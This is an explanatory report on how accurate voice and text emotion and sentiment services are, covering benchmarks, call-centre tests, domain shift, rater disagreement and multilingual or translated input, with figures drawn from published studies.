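*VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 280 English clips, with 40 for each of seven labels: angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, neutral, sad and surprised. The clips average 30 seconds and come from 52 speaker accounts. Each speaker performed a short script in three emotions. The scripts suited all three, so the words alone would not reveal the emotion.

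Random guessing would get 14.3%. The table gives each system's overall accuracy, followed by its recall for four of the labels.

| System | Accuracy | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 44.3% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Speech prosody (Hume) | 38.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 37.9% | 35.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
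| Voxtral Small (Mistral) | 34.3% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Inworld voice profile | 28.6% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | 27.9% | 32.5% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 87.5% |

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Gemini was clearly better than the bottom two systems, but its lead over Hume's system is less certain.

Hume's service also correctly identified 62.5% of the happy clips, 40% of the surprised ones and 5.1% of the disgusted ones. It identified none of the 40 fearful clips, although the researchers would have accepted "anxiety", "fear" or "horror" as correct.

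The best system depends on the emotion. Gemini recognised only one of the 40 clips expressing surprise, while Hume's service recognised 16. Voxtral recognised 72.5% of the clips expressing disgust, far more than any other system, but missed most of those expressing anger.

### The bias towards neutral

The most common mistake was to label an emotional clip as neutral. The six systems gave 1,679 answers in total, of which 761 were "neutral". Only 183 of these 761 were correct, a precision of 24.0%. The other 578 were for clips in which the speaker was performing an emotion. Each system received 40 neutral clips, and together they labelled 183 of the 240 correctly, a recall of 76.2%.

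Fear had the opposite pattern, with high precision (78.3%) but low recall (15.0%). The systems reported it only 46 times, and 36 of those reports were correct. They labelled 113 of the 240 fearful clips as neutral, along with 110 of the sad clips and 79 of the angry ones.

The precision of "neutral" would be much higher in a call centre, because most speech there is neutral. If 950 of 1,000 stretches of speech were neutral and the error rates stayed the same, the systems would correctly label about 724 neutral stretches and mislabel about 20 of the 50 emotional ones as neutral. About 97% of the neutral labels would be right, but the systems would still miss 40% of the emotional stretches. They would also produce about 226 false reports of emotion, compared with 30 correct ones.

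A call centre that wants alerts about distress may not care whether a caller sounds sad or afraid. It could send an alert whenever the label is angry, disgusted, fearful or sad. The published totals show how well that rule would have worked on these clips:

| System | Negative clips that trigger an alert | Other clips that trigger an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 28% |
| Voxtral Small | 62% | 36% |
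| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 51% | 33% |
| Hume speech prosody | 35% | 11% |
| Inworld voice profile | 26% | 5% |
| GPT-realtime-2 | 25% | 8% |

Gemini would have caught twice as many of the negative clips as Hume's service, but it would also have raised more than twice as many false alarms. The systems may differ partly in how readily they report a negative emotion. A customer could adjust this if the service returned usable scores.

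Debaupte and colleagues also grouped the labels into positive, neutral and negative, leaving out surprise. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 49.2%, and they suggest that the coarser task is easier. But two-thirds of the remaining clips are negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would score 66.7%, slightly more than the 66.2% scored by Gemini, the best system.

### What the test can and can't tell a buyer

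The clips are acted, so the test measures expressed emotion. One reviewer checked each clip against the emotion the speaker had been told to perform, and the researchers dropped clips where the performance was wrong or unclear. No wider group of listeners labelled the clips, so there is no human score to compare with the systems' 28% to 44%. Every speaker has a General American accent.

Some of these conditions made the task easier than analysing a real call, but the scripts may have made it harder. A real caller who is angry about a bill will often mention the bill, and a model that processes words as well as sound can use that.

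The researchers work for Besimple AI, a data company. They don't sell any of the tested systems, but a data company can benefit from evidence that voice models need improvement. They published the clips and every prediction, so anyone can check the scores.

The comparison also put Hume's service at a disadvantage. The researchers told the general models to choose from the seven labels, but Hume's service used its own list, which the researchers then converted to the seven. They counted "distress" as sad, "interest" as surprised and "determination" as angry. If the service labelled a fearful clip "distress", the test counted it as an error, even though that label would be useful to a call centre looking for distressed callers.

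The test almost certainly used the Hume service that the company has since retired. All 26 Hume labels in the researchers' translation list, including "aesthetic appreciation" and "surprise (negative)", are among the 48 in Hume AI's documentation for the old speech model. The dates are also consistent with this, since speakers recorded the clips between May 15 and June 2, 2026, the old service closed on June 14, and its replacement did not launch until October.

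The result therefore doesn't contradict Hume's claim that its newer model has the highest overall AUC. The measures also differ, and a service with a high AUC can still have low accuracy. It seems that nobody has independently tested the newer model yet. A buyer could test it on these 280 clips, although Hume or any other vendor could by now have trained on them.

### From acted clips to real calls

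Real calls differ from acted clips in several ways. People usually express emotion less strongly in conversation than actors do. Telephone audio often leaves out high frequencies, and callers may be in a car or a busy room. The agent and the caller sometimes talk at once, and software that can't separate them may attribute one person's anger to the other. A caller can also be relieved and annoyed in the same sentence.

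Kawaoto, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured part of this difference in *Performance Gaps in Acted and Naturalistic Speech*. They trained a wav2vec 2.0 network to classify speech as angry, happy, sad or neutral, using either acted speech from IEMOCAP or podcast clips chosen to match it in size and mix of emotions. The accuracies below weight each emotion equally, so guessing would score 25%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
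|---|---|---|
| Acted speech | Acted speech | 74.5% |
| Podcasts | Podcasts | 47.4% |
| Acted speech | Podcasts | 38.1% |

The network scored 36 points lower on podcasts than on acted speech. Training it on podcasts still left a gap of about 27 points, so most of the drop came from the podcast clips being harder to classify or less consistently labelled. Only about nine points came from training on a different kind of speech. A vendor that replaces acted training data with more natural recordings may therefore recover only part of the loss.

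Analysing the words as well as the sound improved accuracy in some cases. On the full podcast collection, which is mostly neutral, a network trained on podcasts scored 38.7% from sound alone and 58.2% when combined with a text model.

Microsoft researchers Emmanouilidou and Gamper (2025) write in *Exploring cross-dataset generalization of Speech Emotion Recognition models* that the difficulty of transferring models between datasets is holding back adoption of speech emotion recognition.

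*Exploring the impact of noise, language familiarity, and experimental settings* (2025) reports that higher noise levels also made human listeners less accurate, although they could still recognise emotions. A fair test on noisy calls would therefore need to compare a service with people listening to the same recordings.

### Anger on the telephone

Researchers at Apple ran one of the most useful tests on natural speech. *Switchboard-Affect* (Romana, Narain and colleagues, 2025) added emotion labels to 10,000 extracts, about 25 hours in total, from an older collection of telephone conversations. The callers weren't acting, but they were discussing set topics such as taxes or care of the elderly rather than complaining to a company.

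Six trained raters labelled each extract. Their agreement on the main emotion was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They most often confused emotional speech with neutral speech, or one emotion with a similar one, such as anger with contempt. The researchers could assign a single agreed emotion to 67% of the extracts, and tested the models' labels only on those.

Using more expert raters doesn't necessarily solve this problem. For *EMONET-VOICE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) asked people with psychology degrees to rate synthetic voices for 40 emotions. The raters' reliability was 0.14, on a different scale that also has a maximum of 1. Low agreement limits how precise a test can be, because a model may give a reasonable answer that differs from the label.

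Romana and colleagues tested three research models and OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. They published recall and F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Rearranging the formula gives the precision, which matters to anyone who has to act on the alerts:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.257 and a recall of 0.325 on anger, which implies a precision of about 0.21. The table gives the results for anger and the recall for three other labels.

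| Model | Anger: recall | Anger: precision | Sadness: recall | Happiness: recall | Neutral: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | about 21% | 60.5% | 43.0% | 95.1% |
| Odyssey | 9.6% | about 54% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 29.1% |
| Whisper-GRU | 8.8% | about 45% | 42.0% | 85.4% | 93.9% |
| Emotion2Vec | 0% | none correct | 39.5% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

GPT-4o found about a third of the angry extracts, but roughly four in five of its reports of anger were wrong. Odyssey and Whisper-GRU were right about half the time when they reported anger, but found fewer than one in ten of the angry extracts. None of these models would be a good basis for an anger alert. In Debaupte and colleagues' test, GPT-4o found only 24% of the fearful extracts, but was right about 80% of the time when it reported fear.

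All the models did better on sadness and happiness in these calls than on podcasts, but worse on anger. The researchers suspect that people show anger more openly on podcasts, but sadness and happiness more openly in a conversation with a stranger. In contrast, Schuhmann and colleagues found that anger was among the easier emotions to detect in their synthetic clips, for which they had told the voice generator to perform like an actor at an audition and to express strong emotion from the start.

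Even these telephone extracts were cleaner than many customer calls, because the researchers left out those with the worst echo, static or background noise. They also left out extracts longer than 15 seconds, in which the emotion might change. Before testing, they converted the audio from 8,000 to 16,000 samples per second, but that can't restore the high frequencies missing from the original recordings.

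### Customer-service calls

Kawaoto and colleagues, who work for the contractor Leidos, also tried their models on six real calls to an IT service desk. One person labelled the calls and another reviewed the labels. Of 298 utterances, 283 were neutral, eight were happy and seven were angry, so a program that labelled every utterance "neutral" would have been 95% accurate while missing all seven angry ones.

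The models trained only on acted speech labelled most of the neutral utterances as happy, and generally the angry ones too. Most of the other models labelled the angry utterances as neutral. Seven angry utterances are far too few for a reliable error rate, but the test shows how models can fail on ordinary calls and why overall accuracy is a poor measure for such calls.

Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani (2026) had much more data in *Real-Time Mitigation of Negative Emotion in Customer Care Calls*. They work for SoundHound AI, which sells voice systems to businesses, and were developing their own detector, so this was not an independent test. They found clear negative emotion in fewer than 1% of a random sample of customer calls. For testing, they therefore searched for calls in which the automated system had misunderstood the customer, and added some random ones. Experts listened to each call from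 the beginning and labelled 566 utterances as negative and 1,030 as not negative.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 40% of the negative utterances, with 68% precision, when it received only the customer's current utterance. It found 91%, with 83% precision, on a second set that the researchers had selected largely for swearing or open anger. A demonstration with shouting and swearing could therefore make a system seem to a buyer far better at handling ordinary frustration than it is.

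The harder set includes very short replies, such as an irritated "yes" or "no". The experts could use the rest of the call to interpret these, but the model could not. In another comparison, Gemini's recall rose from 38% to 60% when it also received the text of up to three previous exchanges, but its precision fell from 75% to 61%. Services that analyse one utterance at a time may therefore miss some emotions because the evidence is elsewhere in the conversation.

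Precision would be much lower on ordinary calls. On the harder set, Gemini wrongly flagged 10% of the utterances that weren't negative. At the same error rates, if only ten in every 1,000 utterances were negative, it would find four of them and raise about 99 false alarms. The real number of false alarms might be smaller, since the test set includes many calls that had already gone wrong, but a supervisor would probably still spend most of their time on calls that didn't need attention.

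SoundHound's own small model, which is meant to run during live calls, found 49% of the negative utterances with a precision of 67%. These figures are lower than vendors usually advertise, and more believable because the researchers explain how they chose and labelled the calls, although all the calls come from one company's customers.

### Call-centre and voice-stress products

No independent test appears to have measured the accuracy of the emotion or sentiment scores in packaged call-centre products such as Amazon's Contact Lens, though one may exist. The closest evidence is SoundHound's test of its own system, Atento's small test of its hiring software, and the six service-desk calls. A buyer can't use these to estimate how often a rival product would flag the wrong caller.

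Vendors of voice-stress products, of which Layered Voice Analysis is one of the best known, say that small changes in the voice reveal stress, and often that they can reveal lying. The independent tests of these products are mostly old and examine whether they detect lies, rather than emotion. In a 2007 study for the US National Institute of Justice, Kelly Damphousse and colleagues used two such programs, including Layered Voice Analysis, on more than 300 people who had recently been arrested. They asked about recent drug use and compared the answers with urine tests.

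The programs flagged about 15% of the people who lied about their drug use and about 8.5% of those who told the truth, so a company that used them to screen callers would have missed most of the liars. The study doesn't show whether the programs could recognise an upset customer, and a search found no recent independent test of that use.

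## How accurate are text services, and what happens when the subject matter changes?

In a 2023 study, one text service scored 99% on a public collection of tweets and 55% on tweets from bank customers. Text services tend to do well on plainly worded opinions and material that resembles their training data, but worse on specialist subjects and messages that depend on an earlier conversation. General language models seem to make fewer of these mistakes in English, but they often choose a different emotion from human raters, who also disagree with each other.

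### Eight products on two sets of tweets

In *Emotion detection of social data*, Abu-Salih, Alhabashneh and colleagues (2023) compared how eight commercial and open-source products detect anger, fear, joy and sadness, which all eight report. They used a public set of 20,000 texts, each labelled with one emotion, and about 300 replies to the Twitter accounts of five Australian banks. The researchers collected the replies themselves, and two of them added the labels.

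| Product | Public set: F1 | Bank replies: F1 | Bank replies: precision | Bank replies: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP Cloud | 99% | 55% | 63% | 49% |
| TextProbe | 63% | 62% | 88% | 48% |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | 54% | 26% | 78% | 16% |
| CrystalFeel | 49% | 62% | 59% | 66% |
| Symanto | 41% | 17% | 31% | 12% |
| Text2Emotion | 37% | 14% | 20% | 11% |
| ParallelDots | 22% | 37% | 85% | 23% |
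| Senpy | 8% | 13% | 55% | 7% |

Abu-Salih and colleagues suspect that some vendors trained their models on the public dataset, which would explain NLP Cloud's near-perfect score. A bank that relied on that score would have chosen NLP Cloud over CrystalFeel and TextProbe, which did better on its customers' tweets.

IBM's service was usually right when it reported an emotion in the bank replies, but it missed most of the emotions present. Its recall for anger was 1%, which works out to one angry reply detected out of 96. The paper doesn't give the score at which an emotion counted as detected, and the service might have found more with a lower cut-off.

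The figures for fear look like a copying error, because every product detects exactly as many fearful replies as angry ones. If fear is excluded, the published percentages imply an F1 of about 54% for NLP Cloud and 35% for IBM, so both still do much worse on the bank replies.

The paper also reports an accuracy of 77% for IBM on these replies. Accuracy here counts each emotion a product correctly leaves out as a correct answer, so a program that never reported any emotion would have scored 74%, which is higher than Symanto and Text2Emotion scored.

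Sentiment services can also miss many negative texts. In *Commercial Sentiment Analysis Solutions*, every service tested had a precision of around 90% on negative texts, but only IBM's and Google's found more than 70% of them. A company that used one of the others to count its complaints would have undercounted them.

### Simple sentences that sentiment services got wrong

An overall score doesn't show which sentences a service gets wrong. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, looked for specific weaknesses by generating many short sentences from templates. One template combines a negation, a positive verb and a noun, as in "I didn't love the food." They ran the sentences through Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's sentiment services in November 2019, and got similar results when they repeated the tests in April 2020.

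For each kind of sentence, the table gives the share that each service got wrong and an example that at least one tested model failed.

| Example | Correct answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 19% | 54% | 29% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | neutral | 40% | 40% | 74% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
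| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | positive | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 97% | 91% | 82% |

Other tests changed real tweets and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." should never make a tweet more positive, but it noticeably raised Google's score in 35% of cases.

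These rates apply to the templates, and few customers write sentences like the one about Tuesday. But a model can have the same weakness and still score well on an ordinary test collection. BERT, a free language model that the researchers trained on film reviews, was 91.5% accurate on review sentences containing a negation. It still failed 74% of the tests in which neutral words separated the negation from the praise.

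Ribeiro worked for Microsoft's research division, so this was not an independent test of Microsoft's service. The company's sentiment team spent about five hours writing tests with the same method and found many bugs it hadn't known about. It planned to fix them, so the 2019 figures may no longer describe the service.

Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the three vendors' current services, but researchers have run similar tests on other models. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), two open sentiment models scored above 90% on a standard collection, but negation was still hard for the smaller one. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) used texts altered to test negation, typing errors and changes over time. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of the sentiment tests and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74% to 90%, depending on the prompt's wording. These tests differ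 from the 2019 ones, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but failure rates near 100% no longer appeared.

Newer models can still mishandle negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in only 29% to 63% of cases. The test used factual prompts, so it doesn't measure how often these models would misjudge a customer's mood.

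### Why a new subject changes the results

Software developers' messages are a good example of domain shift. To a developer, "kill the process" means to stop a program. In film reviews, "kill" may appear mostly in violent or hostile sentences, so a model trained on them could score the instruction as negative.

*On negative results when using sentiment analysis tools for software engineering research* (Jongeling, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) describes a real message in which a developer reported that a colleague had "committed your patch", meaning added a correction to the shared code. Three of the four raters saw no emotion in it. But in general English, "commit" can suggest trust and "patch" can suggest damage or injury, so some tools scored the message as positive and others as negative.

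The mix of positive, negative and neutral text changes as well. People usually write product reviews because they have an opinion, but most developers' comments just report what happened. Jongeling and colleagues tested Alchemy, a commercial text service, and three free tools (SentiStrength, NLTK and Stanford's sentiment analyser) on 265 comments on which at least three of four raters agreed. Of these comments, 205 were neutral.

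Alchemy found 15 of the 19 negative comments but also labelled 89 neutral and 7 positive ones as negative, so its precision was 14%. With equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative comments, the same error rates would give a precision of 56%. A vendor that tested Alchemy on a balanced collection could therefore have reported four times the precision that a software company would get.

Writers' habits also differ. Developers paste code and error messages into their comments, and often describe a fault at length before thanking someone for fixing it. One comment in the study describes a memory leak, confirms that the new version has "No such leak", and ends with "Thanks!" All four raters recognised the gratitude in it and labelled it as love. Alchemy, NLTK and Stanford's analyser classified the comment as negative, and SentiStrength classified it as neutral.

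Agreement with the raters was low for every tool. Kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.20 for Stanford's analyser to 0.33 for NLTK, with Alchemy at 0.26. The tools agreed with each other even less, with values from −0.14 to 0.25. The researchers had left out 127 comments on which the raters disagreed, so these results cover only the clearer cases.

Kappa rose to 0.72 when the comparison included only comments on which all four tools agreed, but there were just 53 of these. Even so, of the 15 comments that all four tools labelled negative, the raters had judged nine neutral.

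### When a different tool reverses the conclusion

Jongeling and colleagues also repeated two published studies with a different tool to see whether such errors change the conclusions people draw from the scores.

The first study had used SentiStrength on about 60,000 comments and concluded that developers write more negatively on Mondays. With NLTK, the Monday effect disappeared, and Monday's average was in fact the least negative of the week. The second study had used NLTK and found that discussions of security were more negative than others. That result held up, although the tools disagreed about how negative the discussions were:

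| Discussions of code changes | Negative according to NLTK | Negative according to SentiStrength |
|---|---|---|
| About security | 70% | 31% |
| About other subjects | 53% | 24% |

A tool that scores too many messages as negative can still compare two groups correctly if it makes similar mistakes in both. A manager could therefore learn something from the difference between the rows, but shouldn't conclude that 70% of security discussions are negative.

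A larger sample doesn't correct labelling errors. The researchers also compared how long developers took to resolve about 366,000 issue reports from the GNOME software project. Positive reports took longer to resolve than negative ones when NLTK labelled them, but negative reports took longer when SentiStrength did. Both differences were statistically significant, because in a sample this large even a difference caused by labelling errors can be significant.

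One answer is to build tools for a particular subject. SentiStrength-SE treats words such as "support" and "default" as neutral because they are technical terms in software. Novielli, Calefato and colleagues tested it and three other tools designed for developers' messages in *Assessment of Off-the-Shelf SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools* (2020), and found that the tools could still lead to contradictory results on detailed questions. They point to differences in jargon, conventions and message length between platforms, so even "software engineering" may be too broad for one model.

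*Can We Use SE-specific Sentiment Analysis Tools in a Cross-Platform Setting* (2020) found that tools trained on one developer platform did worse on another than tools based on word lists did. Retraining on the new platform's messages could help, even with few labelled examples, if the labels were reliable. Reliable labels can be hard to get. In *Looks Good To Me*, which covers discussions of proposed code changes, experts disagreed about some messages. The tools did worst on negative messages.

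### Sarcasm, politeness and missing context

A customer who writes "Great, another delay" is complaining, but the only emotional word is "great". A review of 80 papers, *Development and Application of Sentiment Analysis Tools in Software Engineering* (Obaidi and Klünder, 2021), lists irony and sarcasm among the unsolved problems. According to *Sarc7* (2025), language models also generally perform poorly on sarcasm, because it depends on the speaker's intent and on shared context.

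*Commander-GPT* (2025) tested four models that accept both text and images on two sarcasm datasets. With the paper's own method, all four had an F1 above 55%, and some exceeded 72.5%. This was nearly 20% better than existing methods, but the models still made many errors. Asking them to reason through more elaborate steps helped little.

Polite wording can also cause a model to mislabel emotion. Curumsing, Cummaudo and colleagues (*Ranking Computer Vision Service Issues using Emotion*, 2020) ran an emotion tool on 1,245 questions that developers had posted about cloud image-analysis services. Most of the questions were about errors or how to do something, but the tool reported love 103 times, joy 100 times and anger only 76 times. It labelled one post about an error as joy, and the researchers suspect this was because the post included "Thanks for the help" and the tool linked "thanks" with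 joy.

Three raters checked 25 of the posts, and their agreement with each other and with the tool was close to chance. This check is too small and uncertain to give an error rate, but the example shows why a support team shouldn't treat "thanks in advance" as a sign of satisfaction.

Short messages give a model little information, but Google's service also failed on short sentences that were clear. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, it misjudged 15% of simple sentences such as "I despised that aircraft", compared with 4% for Microsoft and 3% for Amazon. Irrelevant material can also affect the result more in a short text. Adding a random link or user name to a tweet changed Amazon's result in 25% of cases.

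Long texts cause different problems. *SEER* (2025) tested how well language models find the words in a text that show emotion. Many did better than the average crowd worker. The models' F1 scores were about 0.01 lower than those of the best of three workers on each text in one task, and about 0.1 lower in the task with longer texts. That comparison favours people, because the researchers picked the best worker for each text after seeing the scores.

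Messages often repeat other people's opinions. CheckList included sentences such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", in which only the writer's view should count. Microsoft's service got 45% of these wrong, Google's 62% and Amazon's 68%. Similarly, if a customer writes "This is not what we agreed" above a quoted message from a cheerful salesperson, a service that receives the whole email may attribute the salesperson's enthusiasm to the customer.

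Much of the evidence of a writer's emotion or tone may lie outside the message. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) describes the conversation and the user's history as central to detecting sarcasm on Reddit. In SoundHound's test on customer calls, described in the previous section, the text of earlier exchanges helped Gemini find more negative emotion but made its reports less precise. Context can therefore cause false alarms, perhaps because a model attributes earlier anger to a calm reply.

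Even a correct score doesn't show what caused the sentiment. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner makes this point about workplace messages in *Employee listening* (Green, 2026). A fall in the sentiment of a team's messages could be due to workload, a manager or a reorganisation.

### General language models compared with people

General models do well on broad sentiment in English. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), they matched the majority label on 81% to 89% of posts from online health communities, outperforming traditional approaches. Adding examples from experts to the prompt raised accuracy by up to three percentage points.

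Specific emotions are harder. *HUME* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to Hume AI, gave the same tasks to people and models:

| English task | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 77.5% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 84.4% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Emotion | 45.8% | 37.5% | 35.4% |

The spacing of the scores suggests that each task used only 40 to 50 texts, so the gap between people and GPT-5 on emotion may amount to just four texts. The low human score is more informative than this gap, because if people match the emotion labels less than half the time, some of the models' "errors" are probably reasonable readings.

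A small model trained for a task can do better than a general one. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (2026) cites a study in which BERT-based models detected emotions in developers' messages better than general models given no examples. It may also be hard to tell from a product's name how it scores text. *Can AI Read Between The Lines?* (2025) compared chat assistants and Microsoft's Azure language service on financial sentences. Copilot in Microsoft 365 was less accurate than other assistants, and the researchers found that it used TextBlob, a free programming library, for sentiment by default.

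Subject matter also affects human raters. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), non-expert raters labelled evaluative language in TED talks, and a senior linguist's labels served as the standard. The raters were good at recognising expressions of feeling in talks on business and psychology, but their results varied with the subject. Language models did better than the raters on some classes. A company that moves to a new subject may therefore need new raters as well as a new test.

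### How much raters disagree

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, studied this disagreement in GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments. Three to five raters labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". All the raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and for 6.3% no two raters shared a label.

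Instead of counting right and wrong answers, the researchers compared the spread of the raters' labels with the spread of 40 answers from each model. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two spreads are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common:

divergence = ½ × D(p, m) + ½ × D(q, m)

Here p is the distribution of the raters' labels, q is the distribution of the model's labels, and m is the average of the two. D(p, m) is the sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m) over all labels. If half the raters choose anger and half choose sadness, but the model always outputs "anger", the divergence is 0.31.

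On 2,000 comments, the average divergence was 0.56 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.59 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A much smaller model trained on GoEmotions scored 0.30, but it may have seen some of the test comments during training, which would lower its score. The general models also diverged considerably on comments on which all the raters agreed, at 0.31 to 0.56 against 0.10 for the trained model, so ambiguity doesn't explain the whole gap. These were small or low-cost models, and the strongest ones on sale in late 2026 may do better.

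The models matched people best on emotions that writers tend to name or signal with particular words, such as gratitude and love. They did worst on approval and realisation, which readers often have to infer. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B reported disapproval and annoyance too often and "neutral" too rarely. A company using their uncorrected scores could conclude that its customers were more annoyed than human readers would judge them to be. Correcting the scores with labelled examples reduced the divergence by up to 14%, but the general models still did much worse than the trained one.

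All these labels describe perceived emotion. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) instead used emotions that writers had disclosed as their own, and no model exceeded 40% accuracy without examples. GPT-4o performed about the same as much smaller BERT-family models.

If raters split three to two between annoyance and disappointment, a service that returns "annoyance" is scored as correct even though two of the five raters chose disappointment. It would help if the service were less certain about such texts, but Inoshita and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of 0.20 to 0.24, between the general models' uncertainty and the raters' disagreement. So even if one of these models gives the same answer each time a customer repeats a question, the customer can't assume that human readers would agree on it.

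## What happens in other languages and cultures?

Services tend to be less accurate in languages with little training data, and vendors rarely publish how much less. A vendor's list of supported languages doesn't show how accurate the service is in each one, because "supported" can mean several things. If Polish is on the list, that may mean only that the service returns scores for Polish text or recordings, even if the vendor has never trained or tested it on Polish. It may also mean that the vendor trained the model on rated Polish examples, or validated it by comparing its scores with the judgements of Polish speakers.

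### What vendors claim

Hume AI listed more than 50 supported languages for its earlier service, 21 of them with transcription. It warned that English would "yield more accurate predictions" than the others, but didn't say by how much. Arabic was on the list but had no transcription code. Since the voice model depended on transcription, support for Arabic may have covered only written text.

Hume AI now advertises voice measurements "across 50 languages", again without giving results for each. The company's internal ratings, mentioned in the first section, covered only 16. Hume's October test had 32 collections, the same number as a research benchmark that covers 14 languages. If Hume used that benchmark, its public results would cover fewer than a third of the languages it advertises.

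Other vendors' lists vary widely in length:

| Service | Languages listed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, sentiment | 94 | |
| Google, sentiment | 16 | 3 for sentiment about each person or thing mentioned |
| Amazon Comprehend, sentiment | 12 | English only for sentiment about each person or thing mentioned |
| IBM, emotion model in its Watson library | 2 (English and French) | |

The counts for Google and Amazon include simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Microsoft lists languages as small as Breton, while IBM covers only two, but the number of supported languages does not measure how accurate the scores are. Google Cloud's *Language Support* and AWS's *Languages supported in Amazon Comprehend* give no accuracy figures for any language. Google recommends "thorough evaluation" for some languages, but only in a note on text moderation, a different feature.

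A model trained in a language may not have been validated in it. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (Borisov, 2026) describes models trained on more than a million computer-generated texts in 23 languages, including Swahili and Punjabi. The human-labelled texts used to check them were only in English, Arabic and Spanish, so a Swahili-speaking customer would have no results on human-labelled text in their language to go by. The largest model had an AUC of 0.987 on synthetic text but 0.810 on human-labelled text in a comparison with English-only models.

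### Translating the message first

One way to cover many languages is to translate every message into English and score the translation. A 2022 vendor overview by Intento found that the services it compared covered over 100 languages between them, mainly because one vendor used machine translation. This approach needs only one emotion model, but the model can't recover anything the translation loses.

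Suppose a German customer writes, "Das ist ja wohl ein Witz! Ich habe Ihnen das doch schon dreimal gesagt." The small words "ja wohl" and "doch" express indignation and reproach. On its own, "wohl" often means "probably", so a literal translation could miss the point. Here are two possible translations with invented scores:

| Text that the service scores | Anger | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| "You must be joking! I've told you this three times already." | 0.82 | 0.04 |
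| "That is probably a joke! I have already told you this three times." | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Under the 0.75 rule from the first section, only the first translation would reach a human agent. A manager who saw only the 0.46 score couldn't tell that the translation had caused it.

Even a good translation would lose some information. The customer uses "Ihnen", the formal word for "you". If the next message used the informal "dir", a German agent might take it as disrespect, but both words become "you" in English. Japanese and Korean express many more degrees of politeness, often in verb endings. Translation can also change the intensity of an emotion. The German "stinksauer" means furious, and translating it as "annoyed" would make the customer seem calmer.

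Some languages also lack a matching word for an emotion. *CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites research reporting that Tahitian has no direct word for "sadness" and Amharic no exact term for "surprise". This affects labels as well as messages, because a vendor has to explain what "surprise" means before asking Amharic speakers to rate it.

Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how well translation preserves emotion. They used three small language models to translate English Reddit comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and back again. They then used classifiers trained on the original comments to detect 22 emotions in the back-translated comments. On average, F1 fell by 2.9 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the translator, the instructions and the classifier.

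That is a modest loss, but the test differs from a service's task. The comments went through two translations instead of one, which probably increased the loss. However, English speakers wrote them, so they had no German particles or Japanese honorifics to lose. The researchers also left out comments that any rater had marked as ambiguous.

Telling the models to preserve "emotions, tone, and intensity" barely changed the average results, but it changed the wording of 27.5% to 71% of the translations, most often in Polish. A vendor that edits its translation instructions could therefore change the scores of individual messages without changing its overall accuracy.

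Translation can lose much more of a text's emotion when the languages are less similar. Wiśniewski and Czudy cite a 2023 study in which Google Translate failed to preserve the original emotion in more than half of its translations from English to Chinese, mainly because of negations and words with several meanings. That study used an older translator, and newer ones may do better.

### Using a multilingual model

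The alternative is a network trained on text in many languages, which should assign similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings, whatever their language. If it does this for "I'm furious" and its Polish equivalent, a model trained to recognise anger from English examples can also recognise it in Polish. This avoids losing particles and honorifics in translation, but the model must have been trained on enough text in the language to learn what they mean.

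Inflection makes emotion analysis harder in languages such as Polish. An angry man writes "jestem zły", an angry woman "jestem zła", and a group "jesteśmy źli". A model trained mostly on the masculine form may be less reliable on the others. *Multi-language Sentiment Analysis*, a 2021 conference paper on Polish and English, treats such word forms as something to plan for when preparing training data.

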